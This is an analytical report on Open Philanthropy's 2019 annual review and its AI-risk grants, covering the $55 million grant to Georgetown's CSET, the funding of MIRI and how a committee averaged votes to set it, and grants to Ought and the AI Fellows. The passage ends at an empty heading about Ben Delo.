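# Open Philanthropy's 2019 annual review and its work on AI risk

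## What the review was and what it said about AI

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is an American grantmaker. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, a foundation that Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Most of its money comes from Tuna and Moskovitz. Its staff investigate possible grants and usually describe a decision to give as "recommending" a grant. Karnofsky co-founded the organisation, headed it in 2020 and left in April 2024.

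In May 2020 he published *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, one of a series of annual reviews. It covers everything Open Philanthropy funded, which included GiveWell's top charities and six main programmes: potential risks of advanced AI, biosecurity, criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, scientific research, and effective altruism (the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources). Open Philanthropy recommended over $200 million in grants for 2019, including well over $100 million for the six programmes. Its staff, by then more than 40 people, handled 311 grants. The median time from recommendation to payment was 13 days.

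In each review, Karnofsky copied out the previous year's goals, wrote what had happened under each one, and ended with goals for the coming year, so readers can compare goals with outcomes without searching old posts. Many of the goals were vague, though. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky promised grants of "well over $100 million" for 2019, the same words he had used for 2018, and set no firm dates for the two new research functions he called major priorities.

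### The belief behind the AI programme

Open Philanthropy practised hits-based giving, accepting that many grants would fail in return for a chance at a few very large successes. It also divided its money into long-termist giving, which staff judged by its effect on civilisation's long-run future, and near-termist giving, which they judged by nearer results. AI risk counted as long-termist. In the 2019 review, Karnofsky repeated an earlier statement that more than half of all available capital was "reasonably likely" to go to long-termist work. He added that near-termist spending would also rise significantly at some point, and that the organisation still needed a plan for dividing money between the two.

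The case for ranking AI high among long-termist causes went back to a May 2016 post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016). It defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed test. An AI system would probably qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing another epoch-making technology, or if it could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. Surveillance, weapons or other AI-centred technology would probably also qualify if it were powerful enough to cause such a change directly. The system need not be conscious, and it could lack many human abilities.

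People who read the short definition of transformative AI tended to imagine too small a change. Open Philanthropy later published a note to correct this, with a chart of six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On those measures, the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the changes from the Black Death and both world wars. Transformative AI means AI that would bring about a change of that size.

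Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). He called this figure moderately robust and said he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would yield at least 1%. Without this belief, he wrote, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority.

Karnofsky's evidence was of uneven quality. In the survey of AI researchers he considered most useful, by Müller and Bostrom in 2014, the median year by which respondents saw a 10% chance of machines able to do most human professions was 2024, and the mean was 2034. He distrusted the survey because most respondents seemed to be answering off the cuff, and people who take part in such surveys may be unusually enthusiastic about AI. He gave more weight to long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were working with three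 other early-career researchers on a list of the core problems AI had yet to solve. The list did not look especially long, nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error, and the group's combined view pointed to a probability of 10% or more. Karnofsky acknowledged that the three advisers were his friends, were early in their careers and did not represent the field. He did not expect the post to convince outsiders, since his view rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations".

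Open Philanthropy treated its public case for this belief as weak, and it was weak given how much money depended on it. In the 2018 review, Karnofsky announced "worldview investigations", which are long studies of debatable beliefs that the choice of causes depends on. His example was the chance of transformative AI by 2036. During 2019 the team dropped its other AI questions and worked only on that one.

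### The AI grants of 2019

The 2019 review covers the year's AI grants in two sentences and gives no amounts. In one, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy had continued to support the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, and the research organisation Ought, and had welcomed a second class of AI Fellows. The other, in brackets, concerns a much larger grant to Georgetown University.

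MIRI received $2,652,500 in February 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*.

Ought received $1 million over two years, in a grant that Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2019)* dates to November. Open Philanthropy published very little reasoning for this renewal. Its main argument is in the write-up of an earlier grant of $525,000 from May 2018, which Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* reproduces. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, had founded Ought to study how people and machine-learning systems could reason through hard questions together. The method was to break the reasoning into smaller pieces and automate some of them, while keeping the combined system in line with human interests even as the machines did more of the work. Open Philanthropy considered this research important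 and neglected. It also relied on the judgement of Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, who liked the plan enough to make a grant of his own. The only other evidence was what staff called "minor indications" that Ought was well run, such as a place in a Stanford start-up programme. A third grant, of $1,593,333, followed in 2020.

The AI Fellows were doctoral students in machine learning. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* reports about $2,325,000 in support for eight students over five years, or roughly $58,000 per student per year. More than 175 people applied. Staff looked for students who reasoned carefully, knew their technical field well and had strong academic records, and who wanted to put AI's long-term effects at the centre of their work. Fellows had a "broad mandate" to decide which research mattered, and Open Philanthropy planned to bring them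 together once or twice a year so that they would form a community.

The fellows' topics reflected a broad mandate. Smitha Milli worked on inferring people's preferences from their partly irrational behaviour, which is close to the problem of aligning AI with human values. Aidan Gomez sought ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, and others studied fairness, robustness or the theory of learning from changing data. The fellowship therefore supported people more than a research agenda, and its value for AI risk depended on what the fellows later chose to do. Open Philanthropy funded further classes in 2020, 2021 and 2022.

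At least two sizable AI grants do not appear in the review. Open Philanthropy recommended $705,000 over two years to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for its work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. In December the university also received $1,111,000 over three years, recorded in Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, for students working under Jacob Steinhardt. The field was small, and Open Philanthropy sometimes funded people who also advised it on AI. Steinhardt's views, for example, had helped Karnofsky arrive at the 10% estimate.

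These five grants add up to about $7.8 million, a modest sum compared with total recommendations of over $200 million. The true figure is somewhat higher because the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative had received another grant in January. The $7.8 million also leaves out the grant that Karnofsky put in brackets.

### Which year the Georgetown grant belongs to

That grant paid for the launch of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists it as $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019. Muehlhauser (2019) announced it on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. Yet Karnofsky called it the largest AI recommendation of 2018 in the 2018 review. A year later he called it the largest recommendation of 2019, saying he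 had left it off the new list because the previous review already included it.

The timing of the 2018 review probably explains this. In it, Karnofsky wrote that a new biosecurity officer would start "later this month", and that officer joined in April 2019, so the review was apparently written that month. By then the CSET grant was three months old and public, and it was his biggest AI news. Adding up the highlights of the two reviews risks counting the $55 million twice, while someone who reads only the 2019 list may think it was a quiet year for AI. By award date, the grant belongs to 2019 and raises that year's identifiable AI total to about $62.8 million, seven-eighths of which went to CSET.

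A single year is therefore a poor guide to the usual level of AI funding. *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity that Open Philanthropy supports, gives a steadier figure. It averages the grants database over 2017 to 2019, because the grants are lumpy and often run for three years or more, and adds rough guesses for other donors. It puts funding from all funders in effective altruism at about $40 million a year for AI risk, a tenth of their total, and $185 million for global health. If the average includes the whole CSET grant, that grant accounts for some $18 million of the $40 million. When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it said that even with CSET, its yearly giving on AI stayed below its giving in global health or in scientific research.

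### Plans for 2020 and what came of them

Karnofsky's goals for 2020 were mostly to continue existing work. The table sets them beside the results he reported a year later in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*.

| Area | Plan in the 2019 review | Result in the 2020 review |
|---|---|---|
| Grantmaking | Recommend over $200 million across the six programmes and GiveWell's top charities | Over $200 million. AI money went to CSET, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, research on making models harder to fool, and a third class of AI Fellows |
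| Impact evaluation | Make the process robust enough to start hiring, with a job description ready | Work "temporarily deprioritized" |
| Worldview investigations | Finish three draft reports on transformative AI | Three reports on when it might arrive were public, one of them still as a draft |
| Hiring | Not a major focus | Nine new staff |
| Outside donors | Low priority for the organisation as a whole | Still low, though staff advised major donors who approached them |

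Although outside donors were a low priority, Open Philanthropy had announced a partnership in November 2019 with Ben Delo, co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, who would contribute around $5 million a year for long-termist grants.

Karnofsky had made two research functions, worldview investigations and impact evaluation, major priorities for 2019. Worldview investigations produced public results in 2020, but impact evaluation stalled. Open Philanthropy had planned for 2018 an internal "portfolio review" of every major focus area, covering impact, lessons and expectations. According to Karnofsky, only the criminal justice and farm animal teams produced one, and neither published a summary. To remedy this, he planned a separate impact evaluation function under Morgan Davis that could give "some degree of independent assessment" of those reviews and of Open Philanthropy's effect in a given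 field. He hoped that by 2020 it would provide a much better assessment of at least one or two grant portfolios, and a plan for expanding the team.

By May 2020 the function had completed one major case study and had several smaller ones under way. Karnofsky published none of them because, he said, many drew on frank conversations with grantees and others in the field. He thought the organisation was gaining clarity about criminal justice and farm animal welfare, where its giving was relatively mature and aimed at fairly quick results, but it still had no repeatable method. In the 2020 review, Karnofsky wrote that the work had stopped because of staff changes and a decision to search for new causes instead. He expected no significant progress in 2021.

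Even if he had published the work, the choice of cases would have limited what it could show. Staff wrote up grants that they already believed had "plausibly led to significant impact". That is a sensible place for a hits-based funder to begin, since a few successes should account for most of the value. But a set of probable successes doesn't show how many grants failed, or whether the successes were large enough to make up for the failures.

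None of the three reviews mentions a portfolio review or a case study of the AI programme, and the "hints of impact" that Karnofsky reported were all in criminal justice and farm animal welfare. This is partly because AI grants are harder to assess. A corporate pledge to stop using caged hens can be checked within a few years, while a grant meant to lower the risk from a technology that may arrive by 2036 offers only intermediate signs. Open Philanthropy planned to check each year on Ought's hiring, its research progress and whether other researchers were building on its work. Renewal would depend on whether Open Philanthropy's own staff and advisers found the research impressive. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer who had investigated the grant, was to make those checks with another technical adviser. Dewey was also the investigator for the 2019 Fellows and for both Berkeley grants. An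 independent assessment would have checked his judgement across much of the AI portfolio, but Open Philanthropy shelved that function before it had reported on any AI grant.

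## The $55 million grant to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million over five years to improve the advice that the US government receives about AI. Luke Muehlhauser investigated the grant. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies. CSET would study how new technologies affect national and international security, starting with AI, and offer nonpartisan analysis to officials and major news outlets.

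### The argument for the grant

Open Philanthropy predicted that if AI research kept moving quickly, governments would face growing demands to act, through large funding decisions or regulation. Their actions could greatly raise or lower the risks from AI, depending on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. So it made sense to pay for good advisers before anyone knew which policies to recommend.

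Former Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig had argued in *Technology Roulette* that people in national security and foreign policy often focus too much on technological superiority. Open Philanthropy agreed, and had funded outreach about his report. Having better technology than a rival does not make a country safe, because it does not prevent accidents or "emergent effects", Danzig's term for features of a whole system that do not appear in any single part. His example was the First World War. For AI, Open Philanthropy was thinking of arms races, and of crises in which a country strikes first because it fears losing its weapons. It counted accidents and emergent effects among the most important risks from advanced AI, and thought that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make them much worse. Well-informed officials who took these risks seriously might avoid making them worse.

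The last step is the weak point, because advisers earn officials' trust partly by answering the questions officials already ask, and in national security many of those questions are about staying ahead. CSET's three founding goals don't mention accidents or arms races. They were to assess technology abroad (particularly in countries of interest to US policymakers), to produce reports and briefings that offer practical options, and to prepare people for policy jobs.

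Much therefore depended on who the advisers were. Open Philanthropy checked Matheny's reputation in private conversations with leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking. It believed he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and shared its interest in doing good cost-effectively, and that nobody else combined these qualities with such strong government experience. On his team, William Hannas had analysed Chinese science and technology for the CIA, and Dewey Murdick had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy before she went to Beijing to study Chinese AI. Open Philanthropy therefore knew some of the team well, but it was also giving a very large sum to an organisation whose director of strategy was a former employee. It disclosed this in its write-up.

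Open Philanthropy said the grant was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment. It also thought it would not soon get a better chance to fill one of the most important gaps it knew of. It called the grant "an excellent bet" by the standards of hits-based giving.

### The stated doubts and Matheny's departure

Open Philanthropy published four reservations about the grant. Useful advice might be premature, because the benefits and risks of advanced AI were still speculative. CSET might draw attention to AI, which could lead to early, harmful regulation. The case for the grant depended heavily on Matheny, and if he left, Open Philanthropy "would need to reconsider" its support. Any new organisation would also run into problems nobody had foreseen.

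Matheny left CSET after about two years to take three White House posts at once. He became a deputy assistant to President Biden and a coordinator on the National Security Council, both for technology and national security, and the deputy director in charge of security matters at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. CSET announced the move on 8 March 2021, according to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021).

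Open Philanthropy recommended another $8 million for CSET in January 2021, while Matheny was still in charge. In August, five months after his departure was announced, it recommended a further $38.92 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. With the original $55 million, the three grants total $101.9 million. CSET put the later increase at $42 million, probably because CSET counted a separate biosecurity grant.

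The short public description of the August grant does not mention the change of director. Open Philanthropy may have reconsidered and been satisfied, since Murdick had taken over and the staff he led were largely Matheny's. But it gave no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the promised rethink happened or what it involved. Murdick, whose center received the money, told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first funding was "basically a risk" and the second a "validation". Open Philanthropy published no assessment of its own.

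CSET did well enough without Matheny, its founder, to suggest that the 2019 warning overstated its dependence on him. It had 63 full-time staff in 2023. Matheny may have mattered most in getting the grant made. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), the host, Jordan Schneider, theorizes that CSET exists only because of him. In Schneider's account, the funders had paid little attention to China's progress in AI and needed someone they trusted to persuade them.

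CSET also faced unforeseen problems. According to the encyclopedia article *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the Chinese genetics company BGI threatened former CSET employee Anna Puglisi with a libel claim over a report she had written there, and Georgetown at first refused to indemnify her. In May 2023, Chinese officials said they would cut off some foreign access to public information because of studies by think tanks like CSET. This put at risk one of CSET's main strengths, its use of Chinese-language sources, but in 2025 its researchers still published an analysis of nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military.

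### What CSET did and what it influenced

CSET had published more than 250 reports by the end of 2023, and in that year alone it counted over 300 briefings and eight testimonies (CSET 2023). Its clearest results, though, were in the goal of preparing people for policy jobs. Like Matheny, former senior fellow Tarun Chhabra joined the Biden administration, where he was senior director for technology and national security, according to CSET.

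Matheny also brought in Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. The hiring documents, which the Washington Examiner obtained through a freedom of information request, appear in its article *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets the government borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it monthly. Buchanan then helped shape the restrictions on chip exports to China. The news site Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of that effort.

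These moves are well documented, but CSET cannot take all the credit for them. Matheny had run a federal research agency and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, so he might have reached the White House anyway.

CSET's effect on the chip controls themselves is harder to establish. On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration stopped leading American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, calls this a landmark in relations between the two countries. CSET had been writing about semiconductor export controls since 2020, but it describes its own role fairly narrowly, saying that its research "helped inform thinking across multiple administrations" on controlling the equipment used to make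 chips. When the government restricted the chips themselves, CSET turned to the question of how to stop China from using the same chips through cloud computing. CSET does not claim to have designed the chip restrictions, and its strongest link to them is Buchanan's government job.

CSET makes similar claims about other policies. It says it helped lay the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which put billions of dollars into securing the US supply of advanced chips. It also says that President Biden's order on American investment abroad "reflected some of the same policies" as its February 2023 report, which identified more than 160 American investors in Chinese AI companies. Toner told ChinaTalk that CSET worked closely with the administration on the investment rules, asking how officials would implement them and whether they had the information they needed. Her account is good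 evidence of contact, but the resemblance between the report and the order is weaker evidence of influence, because CSET published during an existing debate and officials could have reached the same ideas without it.

CSET listed the White House, the Congressional Research Service and the National Security Commission on AI among the bodies that had cited its research, but Matheny was a member of that commission, so official citations also need some care. Most accounts of CSET's influence come from either CSET or critics of its funder, and both have reasons to make it sound large. The firm evidence is of CSET's access to officials, who hired its people, heard their testimony and used their papers.

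CSET's advice on chips was timely, since it took up the subject about two years before the main controls. The fear that advice would be premature was partly justified for the most advanced AI. Toner said in 2025 that most of her team were not "AGI-pilled" (convinced that AI with general human abilities was near), and that CSET was only then hiring someone to work on frontier AI. She said that two years earlier there had been a huge gap between the systems people could test and the future systems they worried about. As that gap narrowed, the subject became easier to study with CSET's methods.

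There is little sign that CSET led to premature regulation of AI in the United States. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) highlights research on how agencies could address AI safety with their existing legal powers instead of waiting for a comprehensive new law. Three of its analysts did argue publicly in 2025 against a federal ban on state AI rules. But the strongest government measures connected with CSET's people were restrictions on China, which raise a problem that was not among the four reservations.

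### Competition with China and the worry about arms races

In September 2022, weeks before the chip controls, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI (quoted in CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*). This is very close to the attitude Danzig had warned about, and the White House had recruited several people from CSET.

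Some of CSET's work fits the original purpose much better. It published a series on the basic concepts of AI safety, a brief on how AI accidents could become more costly, and a framework for classifying the harms AI causes. Its Foundational Research Grants paid for technical research on making general-purpose AI systems behave as intended. Even its China research could reduce the pressure to race, because accurate information can correct exaggerated fears. For example, a 2024 report by Sam Bresnick described the technological obstacles facing China's military AI.

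Export controls could also reduce racing in principle, because a country with a secure lead can spend more time on safety. But a country cut off from chips has a strong reason to build its own industry and to treat AI as a contest for survival. Which effect is larger depends on what the controls are for and how each government understands them.

Toner doubts that Washington ever settled the first of these. In September 2025 she told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" on the goal of the controls. Officials could agree on hurting China without deciding what would count as success. She accepted that the two countries were competing, but thought it risky to treat AI as a race in which the first to finish wins everything, because that makes certain trade-offs look obviously right when they are not.

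Her concern is essentially the one behind the 2019 grant, and six years later she still thought American policy didn't adequately address it. CSET did not abandon the concern, since it studied accidents and harms, but the policy effects it advertises are mostly about competition. The best-documented one, which came through Buchanan, helped the United States pursue a lead. On balance, the grant did more to inform the pursuit of superiority than to temper it, though it may have made that policy more precise.

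### The dispute over one donor's influence

Critics in Washington complained instead that Open Philanthropy's money was pushing the government to focus on distant catastrophes. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described a network that included CSET, the RAND Corporation, the Center for a New American Security and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in Senate offices and federal agencies. By then Matheny headed RAND, and Open Philanthropy had given it more than $15 million that year to spend at his discretion. A week later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several more AI policy groups had appeared, most of them linked to effective altruism.

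Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that attention to speculative dangers would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and other present harms. She also feared that the network would promote licences for advanced AI that only a few large companies could handle. Critics also alleged conflicts of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, one of those companies. Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant, sat on Anthropic's board, and Matheny had just joined the trust Anthropic had set up to help govern the company.

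Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that many of its grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that rules for the most advanced models would burden the largest companies most. Tessa Baker, speaking for CSET, said it had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers stressed present harms. Supporters and critics agreed that a shortage of technical experts in Congress and the agencies contributed to the network's reach.

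Raji's first charge fits CSET less well than some other grantees. Most of CSET's research was about China, chips, the workforce and military uses of AI, and few of its staff expected AGI soon. The conflict-of-interest charge is hard to apply to the first grant, because Anthropic did not exist when Open Philanthropy made it. The charge is stronger for the August 2021 renewal, which came after Moskovitz invested in Anthropic.

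The documents published in 2026 revived the dispute because Anthropic had urged the new Trump administration to keep the export controls. Two years earlier, Senator Ted Cruz had complained that AI fellows might be shaping policy to suit the funders of their home organisations. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Washington Examiner itself cautioned that ties to CSET do not show that its donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often choose people who already agree with them.

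No document shows Open Philanthropy directing CSET's conclusions or Buchanan's decisions, but the concern about concentrated funding is harder to answer. Through 2023, Open Philanthropy had given CSET over $100 million, and no other donor had given more than $6 million. A funder in that position can influence policy just by choosing which experts have secure jobs and time to think. Open Philanthropy did not include this risk among its four reservations.

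### CSET in 2025 and 2026

Murdick stepped down after nearly five years, and Toner became interim executive director on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She still had the interim title when she testified to the Senate in April 2026, but her CSET profile, *Helen Toner*, later listed her as executive director. Her priorities for 2026 included the American and Chinese technology industries, the military's use of AI, and more work on the security and governance of frontier AI.

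In 2023, Murdick promised to diversify CSET's funding. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) does not list Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving among its donors for 2025. CSET had expected the earlier money to last through 2025, so their absence shows only that no new gift was listed that year. CSET's *Funding Policy* still lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor in its highest band for cumulative giving.

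Replacing that support will be difficult. The three AI grants averaged about $15 million a year from 2019 to 2025. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University For The Center For Security And Emerging Technology* records a one-year grant of $275,000, about a fiftieth of that average. The largest donors of 2025 were Craig Falls and Google's charity, Google.org, which each gave at least $1 million. Apple gave less, as did Nvidia, whose chips are subject to the export controls that CSET studies. Having more donors makes CSET less dependent on one foundation, but some of the new donors have a direct commercial interest in what it studies.

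## Support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and how its size was set

Open Philanthropy did not have the great confidence in MIRI's research that it had in the founder of CSET, which it funded on one investigator's recommendation. Its staff studied MIRI's research in 2016 and had "strong reservations", but Open Philanthropy increased its support until 2020, when MIRI received its largest grant up to then. The four general support grants, which MIRI could spend on any of its work, totaled about $14.6 million.

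Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI (2024), they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the problem of making such AI safe. In 2013 it began a mathematical research programme called agent foundations.

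Agent foundations is an attempt to work out exactly how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. One research problem in this area is logical uncertainty, or how confident an AI should be in a mathematical statement that would take too long to check. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* presents this work as groundwork for AI that behaves as intended in situations its programmers did not foresee.

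### The 2016 review

Few people were clearly qualified to judge this work, so Open Philanthropy set up a fairly extensive review led by Nick Beckstead, a programme officer. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, partly to learn what another hire might add and partly to avoid papers involving Paul Christiano, an Open Philanthropy adviser.

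Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei divided up four of the papers so that two of them read each one. Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight outside academics, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, particularly whether it would help make advanced AI safer. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

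The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on how a system can reason about computations like its own. The paper's outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Together, the five results looked like what an intelligent graduate student would produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

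The advisers also agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. This was awkward for Open Philanthropy, which ranked AI so high in large part because of the chance that transformative AI would arrive in that time.

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time to discuss the work. If MIRI was right, the unenthusiastic reviews were weak evidence against its research, since it would have received them either way. But anyone could defend bad research against any review in the same way, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to review.

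Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, gave reasons to trust the reviewers. They had mostly described the papers accurately and admired some of them, which he would not expect from people who had simply misunderstood MIRI or disliked its style. Academics had also taken up other problems MIRI proposed, such as how to build an AI that lets people correct it, so prejudice against MIRI could not easily explain their lack of interest in agent foundations.

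### Why MIRI received $500,000 anyway

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Instead it gave $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. Staff thought they could make a case for any figure between zero and $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI".

Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for making a grant at all had little to do with the five results. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of aligning AI with human values as early as 2001, when very few others paid attention to it, and had helped other researchers and organisations get started. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Part of the money was a "participation grant" for the time MIRI's senior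 staff had spent on the review. However, Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk.

Open Philanthropy expected to renew MIRI's grant after a year, but warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing two to three years later without a stronger case for the research. Good results from a newer agenda on machine learning might also be enough to justify renewal, as might "new positive impact along some other dimension".

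### The 2017 increase

By July 2017, Dewey gave agent foundations a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers to build aligned AI if it matured and little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10% because other research would take place, and some of it looked more promising. He was most hopeful about training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He knew of no case in which a complete theory of the kind MIRI wanted had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system.

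Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, replied that basic theory had often proved useful, as Claude Shannon's and Alan Turing's had. He worried about small early decisions that become very hard to undo, and gave the example of the C programming language, which was designed in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. MIRI had also argued in 2016 that alignment could be many times harder than building AI itself, in which case the world was putting its research effort in the wrong place.

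Dewey was excited to support at least some of this work because few other funders would and thoughtful people at MIRI believed in it. But he thought MIRI was about the right size to find out whether the approach was promising, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It said the main reason was a very positive review of "logical induction", MIRI's work on logical uncertainty. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had never found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's research.

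The outside academics had not reviewed logical induction, one of the five results from 2016, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano had assessed it. The new review therefore mostly added evidence that the earlier evaluation lacked, rather than overturning its verdict.

One enthusiast is weak evidence, especially when a funder has been looking for one. Open Philanthropy knew this and remained sceptical on balance. It claimed only that there was now a more robust case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That can justify a grant under hits-based giving, but it is little help in deciding the grant's size. Open Philanthropy set the size partly by aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like a special endorsement,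 because it had by then made several other AI grants.

The drawback of paying a share of MIRI's budget is that the grant has to grow as the budget does, regardless of what the research has produced. MIRI's budget rose from about $2 million in 2016 to more than $7 million in 2020.

### A committee that averaged its votes

Open Philanthropy stopped relying on a single programme officer for the 2019 and 2020 grants. It had struggled to decide how much to give its large grantees in effective altruism, and had found it even harder to understand each one well enough to hold it accountable. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the solution, a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers.

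Members read material from the organisations and met to discuss it, including how much more money each organisation could use. Each member then divided a set budget among the grantees and could save some for later. Each grant was the average of the amounts members had assigned to that grantee.

An invented example shows why the choice of average matters. Three members each have $9 million to divide between two grantees, A and B.

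| | Grantee A | Grantee B | Saved for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | $1 million | $6 million | $2 million |
| Second member | $2 million | $6 million | $1 million |
| Third member | $9 million | $0 | $0 |
| Mean | $4 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| Median (middle vote) | $2 million | $6 million | $1 million |

Under the mean, A receives $4 million because of the third member's high vote, although both colleagues wanted $2 million or less. Under the median, A would receive $2 million whether the third member voted for $3 million or $9 million. When most votes are small, a sceptic can move the mean less than an enthusiast can, because nobody can vote for less than zero. The mean therefore tends to help a grantee that a few people love and most people doubt.

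Open Philanthropy averaged members' votes instead of requiring a majority or consensus, to leave room for individual judgement, which suits hits-based giving. But an average doesn't come with a rationale, and the write-ups of MIRI's grants give neither the votes nor the total budget. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether most members had come to favour a large grant or one or two had raised the average.

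### The grants of 2019 and 2020

The committee's first grant to MIRI, made in February 2019, was $2.65 million over two years. It supplemented the 2017 grant, which still had more than a year to run. Open Philanthropy added to the 2019 grant that November, and the published total includes the addition. In February 2020, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $7,703,750, also over two years.

MIRI calculated that the new grant, plus about $1.06 million of the 2019 grant that Open Philanthropy still had to pay in 2020, came to roughly $8.76 million over two years, or $4.38 million a year. This was about 60% of MIRI's predicted budget, whereas Open Philanthropy had aimed for half in 2017. It was also nearly nine times the yearly amount in 2016.

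Open Philanthropy did not publish more detailed reasoning as its grants grew. In 2016, it had expected to carry out a deeper reassessment after two years, but neither of the later write-ups contains one. In 2019, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee had set the grant's size. It repeated that sentence word for word in 2020 for a grant almost three times as large.

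Outsiders also had less research to judge, because MIRI had started a new programme in 2017 and by default did not disclose most of its work. In December 2019, two months before the large grant, MIRI reported "steady progress" on the programme but disappointment with the concrete results. Committee members may have seen more in private, but the case that Open Philanthropy had asked for in 2016 was no easier to evaluate from the public record in 2020.

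The annual reviews do not mention the largest grant to MIRI. Karnofsky published the 2019 review three months after the award but wrote only about the previous year's support, and he left MIRI out of the AI highlights in the 2020 review.

Open Philanthropy called the committee an experiment, described the members as "a small set of close-in people", and admitted that it was not providing as much oversight and vetting as it wanted. It also believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated these organisations. Donors could easily make that mistake about MIRI, since the long 2016 write-up was still the fullest account of why Open Philanthropy supported it. Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to two internal teams.

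### The money that Ben Delo never gave

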